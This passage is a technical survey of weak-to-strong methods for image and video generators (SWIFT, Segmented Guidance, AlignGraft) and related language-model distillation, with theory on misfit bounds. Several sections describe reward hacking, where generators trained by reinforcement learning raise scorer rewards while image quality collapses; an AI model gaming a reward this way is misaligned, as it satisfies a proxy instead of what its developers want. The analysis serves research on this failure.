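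Other components need different values of a. The table also gives values for one component that is learned slowly and one that is learned quickly, calculated for the same two training times.

| Component | Weak model | Ordinary training | SWIFT, a = 0.4 | SWIFT, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Quick | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.13 |

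The slow component would benefit from an even larger a, while the quick one was already almost right and now overshoots. By the theorem, as long as ordinary training has learned something, a range of positive values of a gives a lower squared error, summed over all components, than ordinary training of the same length.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a single noise level and a model whose features are fixed, so that training changes only how the model combines them. It also assumes that the weak model is an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. He et al. extend the result to a smaller weak model, but only if the smaller model learns a subset of the same components. Real networks change their features as they learn, and a narrower network may not learn a subset of what a wider one learns.

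The argument depends on the model having had too little training time. If a model has already learned everything it can represent and its remaining error comes only from being too small, the correction has no effect on that error, and any positive value of a increases the total error. In the explanation of autoguidance by aligned errors, by contrast, limited capacity is one of the main reasons the strong and weak models make similar mistakes.

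Limited data makes the condition stricter. The target's average moves as described above, but its variance also grows because the formula multiplies the real image by 1 + a. At a = 0.4, the variance is 1.96 times as large. If the extra noise outweighs the correction, no positive value of a helps.

The theorem is about denoising error, so it does not imply a lower FID, which is calculated from the finished images. A lower FID would not confirm the theorem either, because Backour and colleagues found that guidance can improve images while making the individual denoising estimates worse.

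He and colleagues measured distances to the ideal denoiser in a small experiment where it is known, using data from a mixture of Gaussian distributions. In 16 dimensions, SWIFT reduced the distance by 12% to 17%. However, they measured the distance after combining the network's raw output with the weak model's prediction to undo the shift in the target. The theorem is about the raw output, which the sampler also uses, so this experiment does not test the theorem directly.

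### SWIFT's results on ImageNet

The main tests used 18 configurations of DiffusionBench, a common setup for comparing image generators. They differed mainly in whether the generator worked on pixels, on the latent space of an ordinary autoencoder, or on features from a pretrained vision network. Each strong model had 615 million parameters and trained for 80 epochs. The weak model had about a quarter as many parameters and trained for half as long.

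With a = 0.4 throughout, SWIFT lowered the unguided FID in all 18 configurations, by 16.3% to 49.4% (median 31.3%). With classifier-free guidance, it also lowered FID in all 18, by a median of 21.9%, though He and colleagues used published scores for some of the guided baselines and did not retune them. The table shows four of these configurations and a larger generator, RAEv2, which has 875 million parameters and its own form of guidance.

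| Generator | Unguided, ordinary training | Unguided, SWIFT | Guided, ordinary training | Guided, SWIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B features | 2.09 | 1.75 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Stable Diffusion autoencoder | 5.49 | 3.77 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Qwen autoencoder, tuned with the generator | 4.94 | 3.23 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| PixNerd (pixels) | 20.37 | 10.31 | 4.17 | 3.38 |
| RAEv2 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

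SWIFT does not replace guidance. In four of these five cases, the ordinary model with guidance still beats the SWIFT model without it, by a large margin for PixNerd. But the two corrections seem to overlap. On RAEv2, SWIFT training lowered the best guidance weight from 1.78 to 1.20, where 1 means no guidance.

The RAEv2 scores for SWIFT come from the best of 17 snapshots, taken at epoch 140 of a 160-epoch run, while He and colleagues tracked the ordinary model at only five snapshots. This may favour SWIFT slightly, but it probably cannot account for the fall from 1.56 to 1.15.

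Running the frozen weak model adds about 9% to the computation in each training step on DiffusionBench. Training the weak model first takes about as much computation as 10 epochs of the strong one, which brings the total for an 80-epoch run to 1.22 times the usual amount. Sampling needs no extra computation. The longer runs suggest that the extra training computation is worthwhile. With DINOv2-B features, SWIFT reached an FID of 1.50 after 120 epochs, while ordinary training got no lower than 1.53 in 320 epochs. SWIFT used about 45% as much computation, including the weak model.

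If SWIFT mainly corrects for unfinished training, its advantage should shrink as training continues. In a pair of 240-epoch runs, SWIFT's lead grew from 0.12 at epoch 20 to 0.41 at epoch 120, then fell to 0.26 at epoch 240. The later decline fits this explanation, but the lead was still substantial at the end.

As with imitation, the weak model must not be too weak. On CIFAR-10, a weak model half as wide as the strong one gave an FID of 1.60, compared with 2.58 for one of equal width. Much narrower models also did badly. FID was lowest when a was between about 0.7 and 0.9, higher than the 0.4 in the ImageNet tests.

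### One formula with two signs

Li and colleagues' loss for generators can take almost the same form as SWIFT's. If we ignore a small additional term in their base loss, adding the squared distance between the generator's prediction and the weak model's to the loss has the same effect as training on a blend of the real target and the weak model's prediction. With the weight of 0.2 that they used for diffusion, the blend is five-sixths the real target and one-sixth the weak model's prediction, which corresponds to a = −1/6 in SWIFT's formula.

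The table compares the targets for a component when the weak model has learned half of it. The variance measures how much the target differs across real images for the same noisy input.

| Target | a | Average (1 is ideal) | Variance compared with real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend with the weak model's estimate | −0.17 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Real image | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SWIFT | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.96 |

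Imitating a weak model gives the student a steadier target, but the target's average is slightly wrong. In the one-pixel example from the first section, the ideal estimate at heavy noise is 0.02, but each real pixel is −1 or +1. A weak denoiser that returns 0.1 is much closer to the ideal than any real pixel. This could help a student that has learned almost nothing yet, since an average of 0.92 is still far above its own level. Later the same average would limit the student, so the supervision has to stop.

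SWIFT's target is noisier and, on average, too high. Late in training, when the student's updates are no longer enough to close the remaining gap, the higher target can make up for part of that gap.

The theorem does not explain why imitation helps, because in its simplified model any negative a gives a larger error than ordinary training, however short the training. The benefit must come from something the model leaves out, such as random variation between small batches of images or the learning of new features.

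He and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-10 by starting with a negative value of a and then switching to a positive one. FID fell faster at first, but the final FID was not consistently better. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that early imitation saves time without much effect on a classifier's final accuracy.

There is also some evidence that pushing away from the weak model matters most late in training. On CIFAR-10, a schedule in which the push peaked late reached an FID of 1.507, while applying the push only in the middle of training gave 1.827. These are the best results from several runs, so small differences mean little. On ImageNet with DINOv2-B features, SWIFT with the usual weak model was 0.11 behind ordinary training at epoch 20 and ahead from epoch 40. But in the 240-epoch comparison, SWIFT already led at epoch 20, and with a less trained weak model it led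 from the start.

### Segmented Guidance in training

The sampling method in *Improving Diffusion Generalization with Weak-to-Strong Segmented Guidance* also has a training version, which does not need a frozen model. Its target is

velocity of the real image + w · g

where g is the difference between the model's own prediction and a weaker one. As in sampling, the weaker prediction at high noise is the model's own output without the condition, here a class label. Below t = 0.2, it comes from a small extra output attached to the fourth of the network's 12 layers. Both predictions change as the model learns.

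Because the target contains the model's own prediction, the push is stronger than w suggests. Suppose the weaker prediction stays fixed. Training then settles where

v = v_real + w · (v − v_weak)

in which v_real is the average real velocity. Solving for v gives SWIFT's formula with a = w / (1 − w). A w of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a = 1, or an ordinary guidance weight of 2.

Yuan, Huang and colleagues tested several weaker predictions on SiT-B/2, an ImageNet generator with about 138 million parameters. Resource use is given relative to ordinary training.

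| Source of the weaker prediction | FID | Time per training step | Predictions per sampling step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.22 | 1.00 | 1 |
| None in training, class label removed during sampling | 6.02 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Smaller model trained alongside | 13.96 | 1.27 | 1 |
| Extra output from an early layer | 16.02 | 1.02 | 1 |
| Class label removed | 5.88 | 1.23 | 1 |
| Class label removed at high noise, early layer at low noise | 4.58 | 1.22 | 1 |

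The full method gave a better FID without guidance (4.58) than the ordinary model did with it (6.02), and it needs only half as many predictions per image. Most of the improvement came from removing the class label, which alone lowered the FID to 5.88. This step essentially builds classifier-free guidance into the training target and doesn't use a weaker model. The further drop to 4.58 may not be entirely due to the early layer, because the full method also used a slightly larger w and left out guidance at the highest noise levels.

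The smaller model might have done better with more tuning, since raising its w from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered the FID from 13.96 to 10.91. For generators that have no class labels to remove, the early layer lowered the FID from 61.27 to 43.25, and the smaller model lowered it to 45.97.

Skipping layers, which provided the weak prediction for Stable Diffusion 3.5 during sampling, worked badly when training started from scratch. Yuan, Huang and colleagues think an unfinished model with layers skipped is too erratic to be useful. The method worked after a long initial period of ordinary training, but the gain was small.

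### Why this is not elicitation from weak supervision

In the original experiment, the student never saw the true answers, whereas here every update includes a real image or a true label. The baseline in these studies is ordinary training on the same data, which Burns and colleagues would call the strong ceiling. An improvement over this baseline means that a weak model can add something to the true data, but not that it could replace them. The students also start from random weights, like the CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with AdaptConf, so they have no latent ability at the task to elicit.

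Neither method would work in the same way without the true data. Li and colleagues' loss would contain only the imitation term, and once the student matched its supervisor, the stop rule would remove that too. SWIFT could not calculate its target without a real image. Suppose developers used the weak generator's own pictures instead, and its estimates were the correct averages for those pictures. The average target would then be

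(1 + a) · D_weak − a · D_weak = D_weak

so the push would disappear and the student would learn to copy the weak model.

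## Passing a learned reward from a small generator to a large one

Training on real images alone does not reliably teach a generator to draw exactly four chairs or to spell a shop sign correctly. Developers therefore often add a training stage called alignment, in which a program scores finished images and reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to raise the scores. They have to repeat this stage for every new generator, and it takes the most compute for the largest ones. AlignGraft, a method from 2026, aligns a small generator once and uses the resulting change to steer a larger one, which needs no further training.

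### Training a generator with a score

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for language models, to flow-matching generators. The generator draws a group of images for each prompt, and the scorer gives each image a reward r. The method then compares each image with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

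Training makes the sampling steps that led to images with a positive advantage more likely, and the steps that led to other images less likely. An ordinary flow-matching sampler always turns a given starting noise into the same image, so it has no alternative steps whose likelihood could be adjusted. Liu and colleagues therefore add fresh noise at every step and adjust the velocity to keep the overall distribution of images the same. They use only 10 steps per training image instead of the usual 40, because even rough images give useful rewards.

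Some of the rewards are simple rules. For counting, the reward is 1 − |number drawn − number requested| / number requested, so a picture with three chairs instead of four earns 0.75. For lettering, the reward falls as the number of wrong characters rises. For general appeal, the reward is PickScore. Training with these rewards raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 63% to 95% on GenEval and from 59% to 92% on lettering.

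The full objective also has a penalty for moving away from the original generator:

average reward − β · KL(aligned generator ‖ original generator)

The constant β sets how much reward a given amount of drift must earn.

### The scorer as a weak supervisor

Developers want a preference score to reflect human judgement, but *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned reward model as an imperfect proxy for it. In that sense the reward model is a weak supervisor. It is worse than people at judging pictures, and developers use its scores to train a generator with abilities that the reward model lacks.

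This setup only loosely matches the 2023 experiment, because a scorer produces no pictures for the generator to imitate. The generator is instead trained to produce pictures that score highly, which makes some of the scorer's errors more dangerous. If a scorer wrongly gives one picture in a thousand a top score, a student that learns to imitate its scores is hardly affected, but reinforcement learning makes the generator produce more pictures of that kind.

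The result is over-optimisation, or reward hacking, the weakness of preference scores described in the first section. In one run in *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising after image quality collapsed into severe over-saturation at around step 160. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) shows two other symptoms from late in training, with people appearing in pictures for no reason and the style drifting towards animation.

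The type of error depends on the scorer. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that rewarding appearance leads to garish colours and extreme contrast, while rewarding a match to the prompt leads to deformed objects, such as distorted lettering that a text-recognition program rates highly. It also describes evidence that reward models can score noise left over from sampling as fine texture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that combining several scorers helps only partly, and adds a small reward model trained to penalise visible defects.

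*Pref-GRPO* traces part of the problem to the formula for the advantage. Rewards of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1.00 give advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, but so do rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. When all the images in a group are about equally good, training therefore responds strongly to differences that may mean nothing. *Pref-GRPO* instead compares the images in pairs rather than scoring each one.

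The KL penalty also helps preserve variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without it, image quality did not fall, but variety collapsed. With a suitable penalty, they reached similarly high rewards without this collapse, though training took longer.

Fewer good scorers exist for video. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Video Generation Models* that reliable supervision for motion and continuity is scarce and expensive, so developers fall back on learned evaluators that may add their own biases.

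### From a reward to a difference in velocity

AlignGraft does not use the scorer when it generates pictures. Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, keep two copies of the small generator, one from before alignment and one from after. At every sampling step, both copies and the large generator receive the same noisy image, and the sampler uses

v = v_large + w · (v_small aligned − v_small)

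The weight w sets the strength. The large generator's own weights do not change.

The rule follows from the objective with the KL penalty. For a given reward r and constant β, the best possible aligned generator produces each image x with probability

p_small aligned(x) = p_small(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

r(x)/β = log(p_small aligned(x) / p_small(x)) + constant

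so the two copies together store the reward. We can then apply it to the large generator by multiplying:

p_target(x) ∝ p_large(x) · (p_small aligned(x) / p_small(x))^w

In the earlier one-pixel example, suppose the reward is 1 for white and 0 for black, and β = 0.455. Alignment then multiplies the odds of white by exp(1/0.455), which is 9. A small generator that drew white half of the time now draws it 90% of the time. If the large generator draws white 80% of the time before alignment, the same factor raises its odds from 4 to 36, so it should then draw white 97% of the time.

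A sampler works with velocities, not probabilities. At any noise level t, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of noisy images, which points towards more probable ones. With the definition of velocity from the first section,

v = (x_t + t · g) / (1 − t)

Taking logarithms turns the product above into a sum, so the target's gradient is g_large + w · (g_small aligned − g_small). The same formula relates v to the gradient in all three models, and substituting the target's gradient into it gives AlignGraft's rule. Every factor that depends on t cancels, so w needs no schedule.

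### Where the derivation is only approximate

Xie and colleagues call the transfer exact, which is true of the algebra at any single noise level. But the rule multiplies the probabilities of images that are already noisy, which is not the same as multiplying the probabilities of clean images and then adding noise. In the one-pixel example, the estimates at pure noise are the averages: 0.6 for the large generator, 0 for the small one and 0.8 for the small one's aligned copy. The rule gives 0.6 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.4, which is brighter than white, whereas the correct average for 97% white is about 0.95. Later steps may undo some of the excess. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the approximation and point out that classifier-free guidance uses the same one.

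The method is also approximate because, for a half-finished picture, the ratio between the two copies reflects the rewards that the small generator, rather than the large one, would be likely to get if it finished the picture. A large generator might turn a crowded sketch into six well-formed chairs where the small one would fail. The small pair could then steer the large generator away from a sketch it could have finished well.

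The rule also has three requirements:

- The models must share a latent space, or their velocities would refer to different things.
- They must share the noising process, so that x_t means the same to each of them.
- The large generator's noisy images must be of a kind that the small models also produce. Outside this overlap, the difference between the two copies is an unreliable extrapolation.

Like autoguidance, AlignGraft moves the sampler away from a small model's prediction, but it also moves the sampler towards the prediction of that model's aligned copy. Weaknesses that the two small models share cancel out, and if alignment had not changed the small model, the large generator would behave as before.

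Xie and colleagues describe the extra computation as small. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, running two copies of a 2.5-billion-parameter model alongside an 8-billion-parameter one adds about 60% to the computation in each step. For a video pair with 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters, the increase is about 19%.

### Results for images

In the main experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium steered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8 billion parameters. The aligned copies came from Flow-GRPO. The table gives GenEval scores at w = 2 for the copy trained on GenEval's own checks.

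| GenEval score | Medium | Medium, aligned | Large | Large with AlignGraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Single object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Counting | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Position | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Colours of two objects | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

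The large generator improved on every type of prompt, most of all on position, where it had been no better than the small one. Overall, it closed 88% of the gap between its starting score and the small aligned model's score. But it beat the small aligned model only on position. In counting, it started 0.12 ahead of the small generator and finished 0.04 behind the small aligned model. For someone who only needed a high GenEval score, the small aligned model would be better and need less compute. The argument for steering the large generator is that it makes better pictures, but the only evidence for this in the GenEval experiment is a set of examples.

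Preference scores gave a better result. With w = 3 and the copy trained on PickScore, the large generator's HPS v2.1 score rose from 0.3072 to 0.3360, above the small aligned model's 0.3318. The large generator also beat the small aligned model on PickScore and an aesthetic score, but not on ImageReward. HPS v2.1 was not the training reward, so the gain extends beyond the scorer used in training.

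However, the comparison favours the large generator, because w = 3 triples the difference added to its velocity, while the small aligned model has only its original alignment. The same rule can also amplify the small generator's alignment, by adding the difference to its velocity. Without results for a small generator at w = 3, we can't tell how much of the lead comes from the large generator's ability.

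The researchers also tried two FLUX generators of equal size. They used a copy of FLUX.1-dev aligned to HPS v2.1 to steer FLUX.1-Krea, a related model trained separately. Alignment had raised FLUX.1-dev's score by 0.0376, from 0.3087 to 0.3463. With w = 1, Krea's score rose by 0.0263, from 0.3051 to 0.3314, 70% as much. Since neither model is the weak one, this tests whether a reward can pass between related models rather than from weak to strong.

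### Results for video

For video, Xie and colleagues used the 1.3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Wan-Fun. Both are public in alibaba-pai's *Wan2.1-Fun* collection, along with LoRAs that align them to a reward. The table gives averages over 100 prompts for the HPS v2.1 reward, with w = 1. The last three columns are scores from VideoAlign, a learned evaluator, and values nearer to zero are better.

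| Model | HPS v2.1 | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 1.3B | 0.2235 | −0.829 | −0.500 | −0.962 |
| Wan 1.3B, aligned | 0.2778 | −0.403 | −0.430 | −0.430 |
| Wan 14B | 0.2292 | −0.761 | −0.339 | −0.602 |
| Wan 14B with AlignGraft | 0.2839 | −0.314 | −0.318 | −0.147 |

The large generator gained as much HPS as the small one had, and it did better than the small aligned model on all eight measures in the full results. A second pair, aligned to a preference score called MPS, showed the same pattern. The large generator's MPS rose from 0.097 to 0.112, while the small aligned model scored 0.101. Because w was 1, extra strength cannot explain these leads, which are the study's best evidence that a large generator adds something of its own to what the small one learned.

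The lead in HPS over the small aligned model is only 0.0061, though. The researchers used different random seeds for the two rewards, and the unsteered 14B model's score varied by more than that between the two sets of seeds (0.2292 and 0.2376). The gain over the unsteered model, 0.0547, is far too large to come from a change of seeds.

VideoAlign's score for motion quality hardly changed, but it doesn't measure the amount of motion, which Weak-to-Strong Diffusion had reduced. The reward model, HPS v2.1, was also designed for still images, so it gave the small generator little reward for better motion.

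The derivation does not strictly cover the video pairs, because they were trained by passing the reward's gradient back through the generator and stopping early, without the KL penalty that the formula for the stored reward assumes. The transfer still worked, so the difference in velocity may be useful as a rough direction even when it is not an exact record of the reward.

### Turning up the strength

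For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers varied the strength w from 0.5 to 8 (to 5 for GenEval). Five of the six scores rose to a broad peak and then fell, while the lettering score levelled off. Preference scores and GenEval peaked at a w of about 2 to 4. Every score except GenEval peaked above the small aligned model's score. GenEval remained below it throughout the tested range.

At high strengths, the images reflect the biases of their scorers. The PickScore pair produces gaudy, high-contrast colours, while the GenEval pair flattens scenes onto a plain white background, where a detector can easily find the objects. Xie and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, in which the reward rises while quality falls. But in most of their curves, PickScore and GenEval, the rewards that the pairs learned, also fall when w is too high. The steered images may by then lie outside the range where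 the small models' velocities are meaningful.

### The missing ceiling

Neither the main paper nor its appendix reports results for a large generator aligned directly with the same reward. Without that strong ceiling, we cannot compute the performance gap recovered (PGR), but we can tell its sign in some cases. With the small aligned model as the supervisor, the numerator for GenEval is 0.90 − 0.93, so PGR would be negative if the ceiling is above 0.93. For video, PGR would be positive if directly aligning the 14B model gives an HPS above 0.2839, but it could be anywhere between just over 0 and 1.

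Even a direct experiment would not settle what the ceiling is when performance is measured by a preference score. Over-optimising for the score could raise the ceiling, and so lower the PGR, without improving the pictures. A fair comparison would need human judges, or at least models that had drifted equally far from the original generator.

AlignGraft is still closer to the original experiment than autoguidance is. The small generator learns the task from a trusted signal, and the large one gets information about that signal only through the small one. Unlike the original experiment, AlignGraft doesn't train the large generator, and it passes on a change in behaviour instead of finished answers.

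### The same idea in language models

Two methods from July 2026 transfer a small language model's change to a larger one by training the larger model. Both start from on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. This suits a strong teacher, but a weak one can make the student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter student fell from 56.7% to about 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%.

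Their own method, Direct-OPD, gives the student a reward for each token:

reward = log p_small after RL(token) − log p_small before RL(token)

A KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point. The same student, with the same small model, then rose to 63.1%.

Feng and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning directly on the 7-billion-parameter model, a comparison that is missing for AlignGraft. In most cases, transferring the change from the small model gave higher accuracy for the same number of training steps. It also used less compute. A run of 1,500 steps took about 160 hours on the small model and 320 on the large one, with 32 processors in each case, and the transfer added about 4 hours on 8 processors. However, more training might have improved the directly trained model, so its accuracy is not a true ceiling.

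They found limits much like AlignGraft's. Training on longer responses gave worse results, probably because the small models' probabilities became unreliable late in responses they would not have written themselves. The best strength for the KL penalty varied between model pairs.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use almost the same formula as AlignGraft. Their method, W2S-OPD, works with logits z, the numbers that a language model converts into probabilities, and builds an artificial teacher from

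z_large + α · (z_small after RL − z_small before RL)

The large model then generates responses and learns to match this teacher on them. With a 4-billion-parameter pair, an 8-billion-parameter student's average on four mathematics tests rose from 17.0% to 51.8%. The small model scored 48.8% after its reinforcement learning, and a student that imitated it directly scored 46.5%. As with AlignGraft, too large an α made the results worse. Using the difference between two ordinary models, with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, also raised the student's average, to 23.0%, without any reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues do not compare these students with an 8-billion-parameter model trained directly.

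*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) later compared both methods with direct reinforcement learning. The table gives averages over one mathematics test and two kinds of puzzle.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 44.00 |
| 8B student before training | 13.21 |
| 8B, direct reinforcement learning | 45.44 |
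| 8B, Direct-OPD | 37.81 |
| 8B, W2S-OPD | 49.22 |
| 8B, Park and colleagues' method | 60.81 |

Direct-OPD did worse here than direct reinforcement learning, contrary to Feng and colleagues' result. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, and both methods are sensitive to the strength of the transfer, so more tuning might have helped. The scores are also averages over five points during training, which favours methods that learn quickly. With direct reinforcement learning as the ceiling, PGR would be −4.3 for Direct-OPD and 3.6 for W2S-OPD. These values are extreme because the ceiling is only 1.44 points above the small model.

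The best method in the table trains the large model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using rewards from a program that checks its answers. To speed up learning, it enlarges the part of each update that points in the same direction as the small model's change or in the opposite direction.

### Training versions for generators

On-policy distillation has also been used in image generators, though mainly for purposes other than teaching a large model from a small one. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) align several teachers, each to a single reward, and combine their skills in one student that learns on its own samples. *Timing Matters Twice* (2026) describes two more methods with specialised teachers. In *FlowMap-OPD* (2026), larger aligned generators teach smaller ones, and in *Any-OPD* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter FLUX model teaches the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.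 *Self-OPD* (2026) uses no teacher.

A weak-to-strong version would train the large generator to predict AlignGraft's combined velocity on its own samples, as W2S-OPD does with logits. Xie and colleagues mention that a company with one fixed reward and many users could build the steering into the large generator this way to avoid the extra computation per picture, but they did not try it. AlignGraft also requires its models to share a latent space and a noise schedule. *Any-OPD* might help with this restriction, because its teacher and student share neither.

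## What changes when the output is a sample instead of a label

A weak model can give a stronger one labels, scores, finished pictures, or a direction to move in. The table compares the main cases.

| Method | What the weak model passes on | Does the strong model also learn from true data? | Do the strong model's weights change? | Is there a strong ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and DINO | Labels | No | Only a classifier on top | Yes |
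| AdaptConf | Labels | In most experiments | Yes | Yes |
| Class prototypes in CLIP | Labels | No | Only the prototypes | Yes |
| Video quality, one supervisor | Scores | No | Yes | Roughly |
| SELMA's test with SDXL | Images | No | Yes, through a LoRA | No |
| Autoguidance, Weak-to-Strong Diffusion | A direction to avoid | No | No | No |
| Early distillation | Predictions to imitate at first | Yes | Yes | It is the baseline |
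| SWIFT | A direction to avoid | Yes | Yes | It is the baseline |
| AlignGraft | A reward direction | No | No | No |

Among the generation methods, only SELMA is tested by training a strong model solely on a weak model's outputs, and that test includes no strong ceiling for comparison. Li and colleagues (early distillation) and He and colleagues (SWIFT) use the strong ceiling as their baseline. Cao and colleagues' ceiling for video quality is only approximate because the student they compare with learned from different videos.

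### Why disagreement with the supervisor can be a gain

The best-known theory of weak-to-strong generalisation concerns labels. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study models that predict a number. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions, after training, and the supervisor's. They prove that

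student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18.

The theorem assumes that the student fits the weak labels as closely as its class of functions allows, that this class contains the true function, and that the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its functions. Training only a final linear layer on frozen features gives a convex class. The supervisor can be any function.

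The proof treats each set of predictions as a point. Let W be the supervisor's predictions, S the student's and T the truth. Then

‖W − T‖² = ‖W − S‖² + ‖S − T‖² + 2(W − S) · (S − T)

If the last term were negative, moving S slightly towards T would bring it closer to W. The student's class is convex, so the moved point would still be in it, and S would not have been the closest fit to W. The last term is therefore zero or positive, and dropping it gives the theorem. If the class contains every linear function of the features, the term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments, the gain and the misfit were nearly equal.

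In the earlier example, suppose that four photographs of beagles have the true value 1, the supervisor gives them 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the student's features can't distinguish them. The supervisor's error is 0.25. The student's best fit is 0.75 for all four, which gives it an error of 0.0625 and a misfit of 0.1875. These add up to the supervisor's error.

So the student gains from being unable to copy its supervisor's mistakes. If the student's function class contained the supervisor's function, the best fit would be a perfect copy, and there would be no misfit and no gain. Burns and colleagues likewise expected that naive training on unlimited weak labels would reduce the performance gap recovered (PGR) to zero. But disagreement alone is not enough. A student that disagrees because it trained badly is not the best fit, so the theorem does not apply to it.

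A second theorem allows for a limited number of weak labels and a function class that only approximates the truth. If the best function in the class has an error of ε, the bound grows by a term proportional to √ε. An ε of 0.01 gives a √ε of 0.1, which could cancel most of a misfit of 0.12. Another term is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

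Classifiers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the proof to Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures that includes squared distance and KL divergence. The geometry requires the student's prediction to come first in the divergence, so their AlexNet experiment reversed the order of the arguments in the usual loss.

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer need a convex class or one that contains the truth. Their inequality has an explicit residual, which for squared error is

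2 · (student's distance from the truth) · (student's distance from the average supervisor)

Both distances are root mean squares, and the average is over all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. With distances of 0.4 and 0.1, the residual is 0.08, so a misfit of 0.12 guarantees a gain of only 0.04. The result applies to averages over many training runs, not to a particular pair of models. Computing the average supervisor is usually impossible, but the formula gives a reason to combine several supervisors. For classification, Xu and colleagues also find that students with more confident predictions tend to gain more.

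### What pretraining adds

The misfit theorem takes the student's features as given. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when the student doesn't start with good features. In their simplified model, the right answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, which the student has to find. Pretraining on unlabelled data gives the student a rough estimate of that direction.

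A random direction in d dimensions is almost at right angles to the correct one. Their correlation is typically 1/√d, which is 0.001 in a million dimensions. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof that, for hard enough tasks, a student starting from a random direction makes almost no progress when the number of examples is proportional to d, even with true labels. In that case, the strong ceiling, which is the performance of a student trained on true labels, is below the performance of the weak supervisor.

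If pretraining puts the student close enough to the correct direction, training on weak labels pulls it closer. At a distance r from the truth, the pull is at least

μ · r² − φ · r

where μ depends on the task and φ limits how much the supervisor's errors distort each update. This is positive only while r is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guarantee of further progress ends at a distance of 0.2. The student improves at first and then stalls because of its supervisor's bias.

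For three example functions, the starting region covered by the proof extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from the correct direction, but simulations worked from up to about 50° away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of pretraining snapshots from two language model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining continued.

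The CIFAR-100 students trained with AdaptConf started from random weights and still beat their supervisors. The theory assumes tasks that a model cannot learn from scratch, so this result doesn't contradict it. Yao and colleagues accept that regularisation or a better architecture can be enough for this in other settings.

### Applying the theorem to a denoiser

None of these theoretical papers deals with image generators, so applying the misfit theorem to them is an inference. The theorem fits one case quite well. A denoiser trains with squared error, just as the theorem requires. Suppose that a student learns to match a weak denoiser's estimates for real images with noise added. The weak denoiser then plays the part of the supervisor and the ideal denoiser that of the truth:

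E‖D_student − D_ideal‖² ≤ E‖D_weak − D_ideal‖² − E‖D_student − D_weak‖²

The proof is the same when the output is a whole image, because the squared differences add up over the pixels. But its assumptions are hard to meet. Training every layer of the student would usually make its function class non-convex, and no real network can represent the ideal denoiser exactly.

An experiment could test this even though the ideal denoiser is unknown. A denoiser's ordinary loss on real images is its squared distance from the ideal plus a constant that is the same for every model (see the first section). Subtracting the student's loss from the supervisor's therefore gives the gain, which experimenters could compare with the misfit. Early distillation comes closest to this set-up, but its students also learn from the true data.

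Even a confirmed gain would not guarantee better generated images, because the theorem applies to noisy versions of real images, while a sampler works on its own intermediate outputs.

Training on a weak generator's finished pictures, as in SELMA, is a different problem. A photograph that AlexNet mislabels is still real, whereas a generated picture is both the target and, with noise added, the input. The inequality would at best limit the student's average error on noisy versions of the weak generator's pictures. The student could get much worse at kinds of pictures the weak generator never produces without affecting that average. A student flexible enough to fit the pictures perfectly would also have no misfit, which also explains why it would reproduce the weak generator.

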